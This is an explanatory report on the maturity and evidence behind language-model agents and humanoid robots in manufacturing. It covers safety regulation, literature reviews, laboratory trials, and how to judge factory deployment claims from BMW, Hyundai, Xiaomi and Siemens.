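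Frequent approval requests are a problem even when the operator has enough time to review them. If an agent is right 98% of the time, the operator should approve 49 of every 50 requests, and can easily stop reading them. Sadeqi Bajestani and colleagues list fatigue, limited working memory and inconsistency under stress among the human limits designers must allow for. CISA warns that false alarms from AI distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. It also warns that people who rely on AI may miss safety information that the AI has missed, and may forget how to run the equipment by hand. Losing that skill would make manual operation, one of the fallbacks CISA recommends, less reliable.

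Approval requests make more sense when they are rare and come at points where a person's judgment can help. CISA recommends caution with AI that directly influences control, since problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI changes the control logic during operation, CISA suggests using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state to decide when a person steps in. The person then responds to a measurement from the plant rather than judging text from the model. If the thresholds are poorly chosen, the operator will still get too many requests.

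### Official guidance and the robot safety standard

CISA's guidance for operators of critical infrastructure is not legally binding. It says that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning the protection of people and property that depends on control systems working correctly. CISA cautions that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of such sites, and that current AI standards mostly address office computing. It advises operators who still use AI to add its new ways of failing, and a way to bypass it, to the site's safety procedures. They should also set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant returns to control without AI. Better explanations from the model might eventually help with certification, but CISA says it is still unclear whether current techniques are good enough for industrial control.

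The international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Its 2025 edition is the first major revision since 2011, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers its integration into a working cell. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), has clauses on emergency stops, speed-limit monitoring, software that limits the robot's range, and the distance between robots and people. None of the headings in its main text mentions AI or machine learning, so a learned component that performs one of these functions would presumably have to meet the same performance and fault-detection requirements as any other component.

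Those requirements are hard for a learned component to meet. As a functional-safety engineer explains in ELE Times, the 2011 edition by default required safety functions to reach performance level d, or an equivalent level, with built-in redundancy. Level d means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or some 340 years on one robot. Engineers can calculate much of the risk of conventional safety circuits from the known failure rates of parts such as relays and switches, but they have no comparable rates for a language model's wrong answers.

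The 2025 edition no longer requires redundancy, and ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists the division of robots into two functional safety classes among the main changes. Both changes give manufacturers more flexibility, but neither provides a way to prove that a neural network is safe.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Machines placed on the market before that date still fall under the directive, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explains. The regulation lets manufacturers assess lower-risk machinery themselves but requires an outside body to assess high-risk kinds, including safety components whose behaviour is "self-evolving" through machine learning.

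The phrase seems to describe a system that keeps learning after installation, which would exclude a model whose weights no longer change. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, reads it more broadly, to include behaviour learned during training. On that reading, a frozen vision model that stops a robot when it detects a person would need an outside assessment. Intertek sells such assessments, so it has a commercial interest in the broader reading, but a manufacturer that relied on the narrower one would be taking a risk.

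Until July 2026, a machine with AI in a safety function could fall under both the Machinery Regulation and the technical rules of the EU's AI Act. An amending law that took effect that month takes machinery out of those technical rules and instructs the European Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The full text of the amending law is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

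For up to a year and a half, then, the regulation may apply without its specific requirements for AI. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, stresses in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the general safety requirements apply throughout. It also notes that the Machinery Regulation has no harmonised standards on AI yet. In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on suitable standards under the AI Act. Where those are missing too, Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, advises manufacturers to base their risk assessment on current technical standards and the state of science.

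The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. It excludes AI used only for purposes unrelated to safety, such as automation, convenience or better performance. AI whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety is included, whatever its purpose. A language model that runs a conveyor may or may not be a safety component. If a fixed guard keeps hands away from the belt, a wrong command probably endangers nobody. If only the model's output keeps the belt still while someone reaches in, the model is a safety component, even if its maker sells it as an automation tool. The definition does not specify whether an assessor should consider the model alone or together with the guard, but a manufacturer that puts the protection in a separate interlock can much more easily argue that the model is not a safety component.

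## How mature is the published research on LLM agents in manufacturing?

Most published industrial agents are laboratory prototypes, and few papers describe a system in or near regular use. Reviewers often rate maturity with technology readiness levels (TRLs), a nine-step scale that NASA developed to judge whether a new technology was ready for a mission. The table summarizes each level, with an invented example.

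| TRL | What someone has shown | Example: an agent that runs a conveyor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basic principles | Language models can turn instructions into structured commands |
| 2 | A concept for an application | A design for an agent that calls conveyor functions |
| 3 | A proof of concept | The model picks suitable commands for a few written situations |
| 4 | Components that work in a laboratory | The agent moves parts on a small laboratory conveyor |
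| 5 | Components that work in realistic conditions | It does so with factory parts, dirty sensors and a busy network |
| 6 | A prototype in realistic conditions | The complete system runs a demonstration line |
| 7 | A prototype in actual operation | It runs one line in a working factory during a trial |
| 8 | A finished system that has passed its tests | The factory accepts the final version |
| 9 | A system proven in regular use | Production has depended on it for months |

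A TRL applies to a system in a particular setting. Millions of people use language models to write e-mail, but an agent that uses the same model to control a conveyor still has to be proven, starting in the laboratory. Readiness also differs from capability, which Ren and colleagues and *Empowering Real-World* each divide into five levels. A chatbot that finds passages in manuals has little capability, but it can be at TRL 9 if technicians rely on it every day. An agent that coordinates a whole factory only in a simple simulation would have high capability but be at about TRL 3.

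### Readiness in 88 studies

Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, applied the scale to agents built on foundation models, a category that includes language models and VLAs. On 8 September 2025 they searched four databases for publications since 2020 and found 2,341 unique records. A language model scored each title and abstract for relevance. The researchers set the cut-off score using hand-labelled samples, checked some of the rejected records for mistakes, and read the remaining papers in full. They kept only publications that described a concrete application, implementation or case study in which a foundation model helped make decisions. Of the 88 that qualified, 80 date from 2024 or 2025.

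| Band | Levels | Publications | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 1–3 | 14 | 15.9% |
| Development | 4–6 | 66 | 75.0% |
| Deployment | 7–9 | 8 | 9.1% |

The first band is small partly because the selection rule excluded purely conceptual papers. The last band may overstate how many systems are in regular use because it starts at level 7, which covers prototypes. Henkel and colleagues do not identify the eight publications or say how many concern manufacturing.

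They also caution that they often had to infer the level from how a paper described its tests, which can be hard. In a later study, Korth and Benfer (2026) built agents that write production plans from plain-language requests, and tested them in seven experiments on batch sizes and the order of machine set-ups. The data came from an automotive supplier, which suggests realistic conditions, but the plans ran only in simulation. The top band has just eight publications, so two changed judgements would move its share from 9.1% to 6.8% or 11.4%.

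Smaller reviews also found mostly early-stage work. *A Systematic Literature Review of Large Language Model-based Agentic Systems* (Kobiljski, Ciric Lalic and colleagues, 2026) selected 16 journal articles from various industries, 13 of which described an implementation. Two of the 16 concerned manufacturing, and only one of those described an implementation, an agent that plans the production of fibre composite parts. The search required papers to name one of certain software frameworks or platforms, so it could miss papers that name none of them. The review also uses "actual deployment" for proofs of concept, which are level 3 on the TRL scale. Readers therefore need to check where a system described as "deployed" ran.

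*A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) covers a narrower field, in which language models support groups of programs that learn by trial and error to coordinate their work. Eight of its nine works are at the lowest level of its own five-level readiness scale, which means simulation only. The ninth used small tabletop robots to form patterns, which is not a manufacturing task. Only seven of the nine include a language model. None of the manufacturing works reported a formal safety check of the model's output before execution.

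A broad literature search can make language models look better established than they are. *Integrating Large Language Models into Digital Manufacturing* (Ouerghemmi and Ertz, 2025) concludes from 53 papers that these models can improve a factory's operating performance. Some of the benefits it describes may come from other kinds of AI, because the search covered AI and machine learning in general, from 2015 onwards, and one of the criteria accepted papers that mention either AI or language models.

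### Few of the studies move equipment

Henkel and colleagues use "industrial" broadly in their review. The largest group, with 34 publications, covers power grids, cloud computing, transport and similar operations. Another 28 concern engineering and design, and 7 concern logistics. Only 19 fall under production and manufacturing control, and even these include work on mining and farm data. Three of the works listed in that group involve robots, which sort materials, carry out chemistry experiments or work alongside people.

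Henkel and colleagues also found that 71 of the 88 systems aim to assist a user, while 23 aim to control something. Some systems have more than one purpose. They compared these purposes with those in an earlier review of 145 publications on conventional agents and digital twins, in which user assistance did not appear. Planning fell from 35.6% of purposes in the earlier review to 6.5% in theirs. They suggest that the models' limited reliability may be one reason.

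Only one of the 88 systems showed "mobility". The review does not define the term, but it seems likely to mean that a program can move from one computer to another, as it often does in older work on software agents. The figure is not a count of mobile robots, because the 88 publications include work on drones and road vehicles.

A few of the entries do not belong in the count. A study by Xia and colleagues on setting the parameters of a simulation appears twice, as a preprint under engineering and as a conference paper under production. Another entry is about detecting fake news. Liang and Tong's survey is also on the list, although the selection rules exclude surveys. Without these three entries, the share at levels 4 to 6 would still be between 74% and 78%, so the main result holds. The production group is more sensitive, because it would lose two of its 19 or 20 members. (The text counts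 19, but the list has 20.)

Liang and Tong's survey is a poor source of evidence on physical agents for another reason. It names smart manufacturing as the field where these agents are applied but cites only Keskin and colleagues, who used a language model to answer plain-language questions by retrieving the relevant data and presenting them in a suitable chart. They took the data from an industrial extrusion process, in which a machine presses material through a shaped opening, and enlarged them by augmentation, which derives artificial records from real ones.

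Such a tool can help someone investigate a fault, but it does not send commands to the extruder. The augmented data also limit the test, because artificial records derived from real ones may not contain the unusual faults of a working line. Keskin and colleagues leave better accuracy and robustness to future work. Their study is evidence that a language model can help factory staff explore data, which is a task for a software-based agent.

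### The limitations that researchers report

Henkel and colleagues also collected the limitations that the 88 publications mention, 308 mentions in all. The table shows the most common ones.

| Limitation | Mentions | Share of all mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak generalisation and real-world validity | 44 | 14.3% |
| Hallucination and instability | 33 | 10.7% |
| Poor or scarce data | 33 | 10.7% |
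| Computing cost and latency | 29 | 9.4% |
| Sensitivity to the wording of prompts | 22 | 7.1% |
| Integration and tooling | 20 | 6.5% |
| Misused tools and output that cannot run | 17 | 5.5% |
| Privacy and security | 16 | 5.2% |

The percentages look low because they are shares of all mentions of limitations, not shares of publications. In half of the 88 publications, the researchers acknowledge that their results may not carry over to real conditions, typically because they tested only in simulation, at a single site or on a narrow set of tasks.

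The ranking also depends on how one groups the complaints. Instability, sensitivity to wording and output that cannot run all concern the model's output. Together they account for 72 mentions, or 23.4%, more than any single entry in the table.

Henkel and colleagues caution that none of these counts measures severity. A slow response can rule out an agent for a moving belt even if only one paper mentions the delay. Researchers also vary in how fully they describe their systems' weaknesses, so a frank paper contributes more to the table than a careless one. Henkel and colleagues also suggest that both the model and the engineering needed for reliable execution and monitoring in the plant limit many of these systems.

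The review credits 37 of the 88 systems (42.0%) with "dealing with uncertainty", compared with about 7% in the earlier review of conventional agents and digital twins. This seems to contradict the table, since unstable output is among the most common complaints about these systems.

The two figures concern different kinds of uncertainty. Suppose an operator types "the last belt is sticking again" without giving the belt's number. A conventional program would probably reject the message. A language model can work out from a description of the plant which conveyor comes last and propose a slow test run. The agent has then dealt with input uncertainty, meaning missing or ambiguous information. But the same system can also show output uncertainty. If the operator sends the same message again, the model may propose a full stop instead, or name a conveyor that does not exist.

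The strength and the weakness are also connected, because a model that accepts an incomplete message has to guess the rest. The 42% figure does not measure how often such guesses are right, because Henkel and colleagues did not test the systems. They credited a system with an ability if the text of the paper describing it gave explicit evidence of that ability.

The review's count of 27 systems with real-time capability needs the same care, because Henkel and colleagues accepted papers' claims to work in "real time" even when a paper gave no response time or only a sensor component was fast. The review also records 29 complaints about cost and latency combined.

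### Studies that used machines

One of the 88 publications does describe an agent that directs machines. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-based multi-agent manufacturing system for intelligent shopfloor*, connected Alibaba's model Qwen to a laboratory factory in Wuxi, China. The laboratory has warehouses, automated transport vehicles, lathes, milling and engraving machines, and robot arms. The model decides which machine should process each workpiece next:

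1. When a machine finishes a workpiece, its software invites bids from the machines that can carry out the next step.
2. Each of these machines returns a short description of its current state.
3. Software combines the bids and the goal, such as finishing all orders as early as possible, into a question in plain language.
4. The model analyses the options, and a second call to the model extracts the name of the chosen machine from that analysis.
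5. Ordinary software sends the workpiece there and prepares the machine's control file.

Zhao and colleagues first tried this on 15 standard scheduling problems, with up to 15 machines and 30 orders. They compared the model with three simple ways of choosing a machine: at random, by shortest processing time, and by smallest workload. They ran each problem under three rules for which waiting workpiece goes first, for a total of 45 comparisons. The model finished all the orders soonest in 39 of them.

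The model's 39 wins are a good result, but the simple rules it beat are weak competition. Zhao and colleagues did not compare it with optimisation algorithms or reinforcement learning, which they describe as excellent for small-scale scheduling. The study therefore does not show whether a factory would do better with conventional scheduling software.

In the physical laboratory, Zhao and colleagues used random orders based on past production. The model again finished soonest under every rule for the waiting workpieces, but they present the times only in a bar chart and do not state how many orders or runs it covers. Choosing the machine with the smallest workload did worse than choosing at random, although it had beaten random choice in 38 of the 45 simulated comparisons. They take this as a sign that no single rule suits every situation, but the laboratory results may also reflect chance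 in one small batch of orders.

The experiment shows that a language model's decisions can reach real machine tools and keep workpieces moving. Its mistakes would usually be mild, because a poor choice of machine mainly causes delay. Choosing a machine that cannot do the job would be worse. Zhao and colleagues warn that the model might do this, and they forbid it in the prompt. Software could rule it out by checking the model's answer against the list of bidders.

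Jonghan Lim and Ilya Kovalenko, at Pennsylvania State University, have moved from simulation towards assembly hardware. Lim and Kovalenko (2025), in *A Large Language Model-Enabled Control Architecture for Dynamic Resource Capability Exploration*, simulated a factory in which a machine breaks down and another has to take over its work. Each remaining machine $i$ gets a score,

$$S_i = \sum_j w_j\, f_j(x_{ij})$$

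where $x_{ij}$ is a measurement such as throughput or breakdown rate, $f_j$ puts it on a common scale, and $w_j$ is the weight that the language model gives it. The machine with the highest score takes over, with new settings such as a longer reach for a robot.

Before the change takes effect, software checks that the model's reply has the right format, that the machine exists, and that the settings are within its operating and safety limits. If a check fails, the model receives the reason and tries again. These checks limit the settings but not the weights, so the model can still choose an unsuitable machine for a poor reason. In the simulation, throughput was higher than with existing approaches.

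A related paper from the same month, *Dynamic Task Adaptation for Multi-Robot Manufacturing Systems with Large Language Models* (2025), covers reassigning tasks among several robots and leaves assembly to future work. Lim, Kovalenko and two colleagues addressed assembly in *Adaptive task planning and coordination in multi-agent manufacturing systems* (2026), using a task board, which is a test board for small assembly jobs. The language model receives a product requirement that nobody modelled in advance, looks up what the available equipment can do, and translates the requirement into operations.

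The paper reports three case studies of increasing complexity. According to its abstract, the system produced executable operations and made better use of the equipment. The abstract doesn't give the number of attempts, a success rate or a basis for comparison. Three case studies can show that the method works for different jobs, but estimating its reliability on each job requires counts of successes and failures.

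Other recent work also involves physical assembly. In *CoViLLM* (Zhao, Lim and colleagues, 2026; not the same Zhao as in the Wuxi study), a person and a robot assembled known, customised and new products on a task board designed by NIST. *AssemPlanner* (2026) describes agents that plan an assembly from a plain-language request, and reports a test on a physical, reconfigurable line that assembles a pressure valve. All three papers appeared after Henkel and colleagues finished their search, so a new search would find more work with hardware.

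### Single demonstrations and repeated trials

Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents*, note that many studies of manufacturing agents report one carefully chosen demonstration. They name two exceptions, one of which repeated its comparisons on a physical testbed. A single demonstration is weak evidence of reliability because an agent that fails half the time can still produce one good run.

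*CRAFT-AI* (2026) describes an agent that turns plain-language requests into digital models of production lines, and reports five illustrative tasks. One request needed a curved conveyor, which the agent had no stored knowledge of, and the agent could not complete the model. It succeeded after the user changed the conveyor and a sensor in the request. A single demonstration could have missed this weakness, but five tasks are still too few to estimate how often it would occur in a factory.

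Ajenifujah and colleagues, from the University of Michigan and General Motors, designed a test that separates an agent's mistakes from those of its tools. It uses sensor recordings from ultrasonic welding, which uses vibration to join metal parts, such as those in batteries. Existing software estimates how worn the welding tool was during each weld from these recordings. The agent must run this software on a series of welds, then answer a question, such as which of eight welds shows the most tool wear. The researchers compute the correct answer from the same software, so a wrong answer must be the agent's mistake.

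They gave six models the same six tasks, three times each, in July 2026.

| Model | Correct answers out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | 18 each |
| o4-mini | 17 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7 |

In a separate set of 72 attempts, the researchers traced all 15 failures to the agents. Some agents did not check all the welds they needed. Others loaded all eight welds at once and then named the first on the list. Still others invented inputs for a tool that takes none, received error messages and answered anyway. These failures show output uncertainty without input uncertainty, because the instructions were clear and the tools returned the right values.

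The perfect scores suggest that some complaints in the 2024 and 2025 literature about instability are out of date, at least for simple questions about a few items. But 18 correct answers are too few to rule out a substantial failure rate, especially as they come from six tasks repeated three times each. An answer scored as correct in this test can also still be wrong about the weld. For example, the software that judges the metal surface was right only 56.8% of the time on welds made with a tool condition missing from its training data.

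Published tests tend to have either many trials or real machines. Ajenifujah and colleagues used recorded data. Köhle and colleagues ran 270 simulations, and the PLCWorld benchmark has 473 simulated test cases. The Wuxi laboratory used real lathes and milling machines but did not state the number of runs. This trade-off may arise because repeating a physical test takes material, machine time and someone to clear up after a failure. As a result, the studies with the most statistically reliable error rates leave out worn parts, slipping grippers and other faults of real equipment.

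### Systems that nobody publishes

The research literature probably also misses some of the most mature systems. Henkel and colleagues point out that a company may keep a working agent secret to protect its intellectual property or honour a confidentiality agreement. Its engineers also have little reason to write a paper once the system is past the prototype stage. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* gives a similar caution about unpublished industrial systems. The search found eight publications at levels 7 to 9, but the number of agents at work in factories could be much higher. Evidence of unpublished agents has to come largely from the companies that sell or use them.

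## What do reports from working factories establish?

A company can announce that a robot "works in our factory" after any of four things has happened:

- Someone has shown the robot doing a task there.
- The robot has run in production, handling parts for products that customers buy.
- It has run without help from people.
- It has done better than the method the factory used before.

None of these guarantees the next. A robot can run in production for months but need an engineer to reset it every hour, or work without help but more slowly than the worker it replaced.

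### Demonstrations and plans at BMW and Hyundai

In June 2026, BMW presented Figure 03, a humanoid robot from the Californian company Figure AI, at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Parts arrive there unsorted in large containers. The robot puts them into a trolley in the order assembly workers will need them, a job known as sequencing. According to Torka, in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, conventional automation then takes the parts to the assembly line, using either an automated tugger train or a transport robot.

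The robot runs on Helix 02, which Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) describes as a VLA that coordinates the hands, arms, torso and feet. The model therefore determines how the robot grasps a part, shifts its weight and pulls the trolley. The correct sequence depends on which cars are coming down the line, so the plant's ordinary production software presumably supplies it. Neither company mentions a separate language model that plans the work.

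Figure calls the event a "first demonstration" and gives no running time, success rate or number of interventions. In Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*, a BMW spokesperson says the aim for now is to validate the application and gain experience. The only comparison with existing practice is in The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. It quotes BMW's head of logistics at the plant as saying that the robots are "still slower than humans", though advancing fast.

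BMW Group says it tests humanoid robots in the laboratory, then in a "test deployment" under production conditions, and only then in a pilot. AEON, a robot from the technology company Hexagon, had its first test deployment at BMW's Leipzig plant in December 2025. The pilot, in battery assembly and component production, began in June 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *BMW erprobt humanoide Roboter in Produktion* (2026).

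Hyundai has the largest plan. *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company intends to put about 25,000 Atlas robots, made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, into Hyundai and Kia factories over the next few years. Its training centre in Georgia imitates a car plant. *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人* (IT之家, 2026) reports that trainers there currently steer the robots by remote control, and that factory work is due to start in 2028 with sequencing. The model can learn from movements that a trainer steers, but they are not evidence of what it can do alone. In November, the headline of *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (The Korea Daily, 2026) described Atlas as "deployed" to a semiconductor factory, but its purpose there is real-world testing.

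### Figure 02's months in production

The evidence is better for an earlier robot, Figure 02, which worked in the Spartanburg body shop in 2025. It took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a welding fixture to within 5 millimetres. Conventional six-axis robots then welded the parts and fed them into the main line.

Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports an 11-month deployment in which the robots worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that there were two robots. BMW confirms the 30,000 cars but gives the period as ten months. The customer's confirmation makes this good evidence that the robots ran in production.

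At ten hours a shift, 1,250 hours of regular work is 125 shifts, or 25 five-day weeks. That fits Figure's mention of six months of daily running, so testing and preparation probably took up much of the rest of the period. If the total combines the hours of two robots that worked side by side, the period of regular work was shorter still.

Figure set three targets for the robot:

| Measure | Target | Published result |
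|---|---|---|
| Cycle time | 84 seconds, of which 37 for loading | None |
| Cycles with all three parts in the right place | More than 99% per shift | None |
| Times a person had to pause or reset the robot | None per shift | None |

At three parts per cycle, the 90,000 parts took 30,000 cycles. Over 1,250 hours, that averages one cycle every 150 seconds, well above the target of 84. The robot may still have met the target, because the running time could include long waits for the line. The robot also averaged 240 cycles per shift, so it could have misloaded two cycles in every shift, or 250 over the whole deployment, and still met the placement target.

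Figure writes that it logged every intervention, so the missing results probably exist. The company reports "minimal hardware failures" without giving a number and names the forearm as the part that failed most often. BMW describes the work as safe but gives no count of emergency stops, contacts with people or near misses. The published numbers come from Figure and BMW, which both want the project to look successful.

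Figure does not name a language model or a VLA in its account of this deployment, so the account is useful evidence about humanoid robots in a car plant but provides little evidence about LLM-powered agents. The model used in Figure 03 is known, but the robot's results are not.

### Xiaomi's eight-hour shift

Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of phones and cars, tests its robots in its own car factory, so no separate customer can confirm its numbers. It has published more of them than Figure has for Spartanburg.

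In March 2026, a Xiaomi robot spent three hours loading self-tapping nuts, with a success rate of 90.2%. By July the rate had risen to 98%, compared with a 99% pass rate for human workers, according to 辛 (2026), in *小米机器人亮出4个月“实习成绩单”*. The robot therefore still failed twice as often as a person. Parolari (2026), in *Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela*, points out that the 98% applies to a single task and that people still had to intervene. The robot had reached 90% on two newer jobs, folding empty boxes and sequencing the side covers of centre consoles.

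On 3 November, in its latest announcement, Xiaomi presented a full eight-hour shift at the same side-cover station. Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026) reports Xiaomi's statements that the robot met the day's production requirements and corrected its own errors. Maxam (2026), in *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*, adds that two humanoids shared the shift with autonomous mobile robots, and that Xiaomi claims nobody had to intervene. But Maxam notes, citing the news site Electrek, that Xiaomi did not give the number of parts or the success rate for the shift.

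The 98% success rate often mentioned in coverage of the shift is for the nuts. The last published rate for the covers is 90%, from July. Parolari reports that the robots follow a 76-second cycle. If that also holds for the covers, an eight-hour shift has about 380 cycles, and at 90% about 38 of them would fail, or one every 13 minutes. The robots would have had to correct each failure themselves. They may well have improved since July, and 辛 describes how a robot that fails to insert a part detects the resistance, adjusts its grip and tries again. A success rate for the shift would show how much they improved.

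Qué!'s *Los robots humanoides de Xiaomi ya trabajan 8 horas seguidas* (2026) reports doubts about how much of the video shows real autonomy. "No intervention" may or may not exclude an operator who steers the robot remotely for a few seconds, a worker who straightens a box before the robot reaches it, or someone who re-sorts the misplaced covers after the shift.

The choice of shift matters too. Suppose a robot gets through only one shift in five without help. If the company films ten shifts, the chance that at least one is clean is

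$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

There is no sign that Xiaomi selected its shift in this way, but a single successful shift can't rule that out the way the results of every shift in November could.

It is also unclear whether the factory robots used a language model. Gasgoo does not name the model that controlled them, and it links Xiaomi's newest model, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, to a separate trial in staff apartments.

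### Better than what?

The best-known software assistants for factories are built around a language model. Siemens sells a family of them under the name Industrial Copilot and has used one, the Copilot for Operations, across the soldering machines in its own electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany. According to All About Industries, when a machine reports an error code, the assistant explains it in ordinary language and suggests solutions based on that machine's characteristics and history. The assistant is a software-based agent because the soldering machine still runs on its conventional controls and a technician decides what to do.

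Siemens (2025) reports that pilot projects with its maintenance assistant cut the time spent on reactive maintenance (repairs after a breakdown) by an average of 25%. The assistant is the only system discussed here with a published figure for improvement over the existing method.

The figure comes from the seller, and several things besides the assistant could have contributed to it. The faults during the pilot may have been easier than those before it, or the technicians may have worked faster because they knew someone was timing them. A plant could check this by assigning faults at random to technicians with and without the assistant. It would also have to count the faults that return, because a technician who follows a plausible but wrong suggestion may finish early and then have to repair the same machine again the next day.

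BMW Group developed a similar assistant in-house after a pilot in the body shop at Dingolfing, in Bavaria. It searches maintenance instructions, summarises them and answers questions in a chat. BMW considers its results more accurate than those of a conventional search engine, which is the right comparison because technicians would otherwise use one. The assistant links to its sources, so a technician can check a summary against the original before opening the machine.

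People disagree about what the robots should be compared with. Figure argues that fixed automation cannot do the sequencing job, because parts and containers never arrive in quite the same position. Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, told the New York Times that there are often simpler and cheaper ways to automate basic tasks such as sorting parts. He called humanoids "a million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem." Testing his objection would require comparing Figure 03 with simpler automation, not only with a human worker.

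The argument also doesn't separate the benefits of the robot's learned model from those of its legs. Helix 02 may well be better than a fixed program at handling parts that have shifted in their box, but that doesn't mean the robot needs legs. General Motors is trying robots with arms and hands but no legs, and its chief product officer, Sterling Anderson, considers wheels much more useful than legs in a car plant. A fair test would therefore include a wheeled robot with a similar learned model, as well as a person and a conventional machine.

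### What a run without accidents can show

Accidents are rare even with fairly dangerous equipment, so a short run without one proves little. If an event has probability $p$ in each cycle and the cycles are independent, the chance of getting through $n$ cycles without it is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

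$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 clean cycles, the true rate could still be one event per 1,000 cycles. For rare injuries that is a very weak assurance.

Neither company reports an injury count for Figure 02's roughly 30,000 cycles, but it seems likely that nobody was injured. If so, the upper bound on the injury rate is one per 10,000 cycles. At 240 cycles per shift, that rate would mean an injury every 42 shifts, or about every two months, so the record cannot rule out a rate that nobody would accept. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require three million cycles without an injury, which would take a single station 48 years. A hundred stations could do it in about six months, so large fleets will eventually provide much stronger evidence than pilots can.

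The calculation also needs the number of trials. At Hyundai's plant in Georgia, wheeled robots carry finished cars to the test stations. "We've never hit a pole," the plant's assembly manager told the New York Times. That would be an excellent record after 300,000 trips, but after 300 it would still be compatible with a collision on one trip in a hundred.

Factory cycles are not fully independent, so $3/n$ is usually too optimistic. Cycles in the same shift share a batch of parts, the lighting, a software version and any misaligned camera. In the extreme case, all the cycles in a shift succeed or fail together. Figure 02's 30,000 cycles would then count as 125 trials, one for each shift, and the upper bound would be 2.4% of shifts. The right answer lies somewhere between the two calculations, and finding it would require results for each shift.

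Changes over time cause a similar problem. A robot may run well for 1,000 hours before a cable in its forearm wears out. If the supplier then redesigns the wrist, as Figure did for Figure 03, or retrains the model, the old cycles are evidence only about the earlier version.

A record without injuries may also be due more to the surroundings than to the robot. If a fence keeps everyone out of reach, the robot could move erratically all day without hurting anyone. The relevant number is then the time people spent within reach, which may be a few minutes per shift. BMW says that safety experts at Spartanburg considered clearances and spacing early on. That is good practice, but it makes the absence of injuries there weak evidence of how the robot would behave in a crowded aisle.

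Near misses and protective stops are useful to record because they happen more often than injuries. A plant that records 30 protective stops in 30,000 cycles can investigate their causes and see whether the rate falls after a change. It could not make that comparison from month to month if it reported only "no injuries".

### What a convincing report would contain

Each of the four claims needs its own evidence.

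| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Someone has shown it | An uncut recording, with the number of attempts made that day |
| It ran in production | Start and end dates, hours, number of cycles and output, confirmed by the customer |
| It ran without help | A log of every intervention, including remote control and corrections after the shift |
| It did better than the existing method | Speed, defects, stoppages and full cost for both methods at the same station |

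A report should also state what the model decided, which version was running and when that version changed. Otherwise a reader may credit a language model with the work of a scheduling program, or credit a new model with the record of an old one. The company should choose the reporting period and define success before it starts measuring, and then report the results from every shift in that period.

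Reports that give a robot's success rate also need to give the time lost after each failure. At 240 cycles per shift, a robot with a 99% success rate fails an average of 2.4 times per shift. If a worker clears each failure in 30 seconds, the line loses just over a minute. If each failure stops the line for ten minutes, the line loses 24 minutes, or 4% of a ten-hour shift, and the robot could cost more than it saves.

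The full cost of a robot includes the people who look after it. If an engineer from the supplier stands beside it throughout a pilot, the pilot has not saved any labour, even if the engineer rarely touches anything. The comparison should also use the same product and similar working conditions, since a new line may make any method look better than it did on the old one.

Finally, someone other than the supplier should take the measurements or at least check the logs. The customer is a more reliable source than the supplier, but it is not neutral once it has announced the project to the press. An outside auditor with access to the raw records would be more reliable than either.

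### Why companies keep these figures private

The companies do not explain why they publish so little, but they probably have several commercial reasons. Competitors could use cycle times and stoppages at a BMW plant to work out how fast and how reliably its lines run. A supplier that published an exact success rate would risk an unfavourable comparison with another robot, and customers could use an intervention count to work out how much labour they would actually save.

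A supplier that needs investors' confidence also has good reason to publish the number of cars and leave out the number of resets. Figure wants to increase its production capacity from 12,000 robots a year to 100,000 within four years, according to Automotive Logistics. That depends on confidence that the robots will sell, and the market is nervous. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) reports that Boston Dynamics has shelved a stock listing and that Chinese regulators have slowed a rush of humanoid companies to the stock market.

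Detailed results could also cause trouble with employees. Hyundai workers in South Korea went on strike in July 2026 to demand a say in how the company uses robots. A table showing how many people one robot replaces would be useful to union negotiators as well as buyers. Records of near misses carry a legal risk, because an injured worker's lawyer could cite them as proof that the company knew of a danger.

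Suppliers do publish rates when the comparison favours them. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) describes Figure's report, in September 2026, that its robots had completed 56% of trials of household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes. That rate is low, but a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour completed only 9%. Figure counted a trial as successful only if the robot finished the whole task, which is a stricter and clearer standard than any it has published for its results at Spartanburg.

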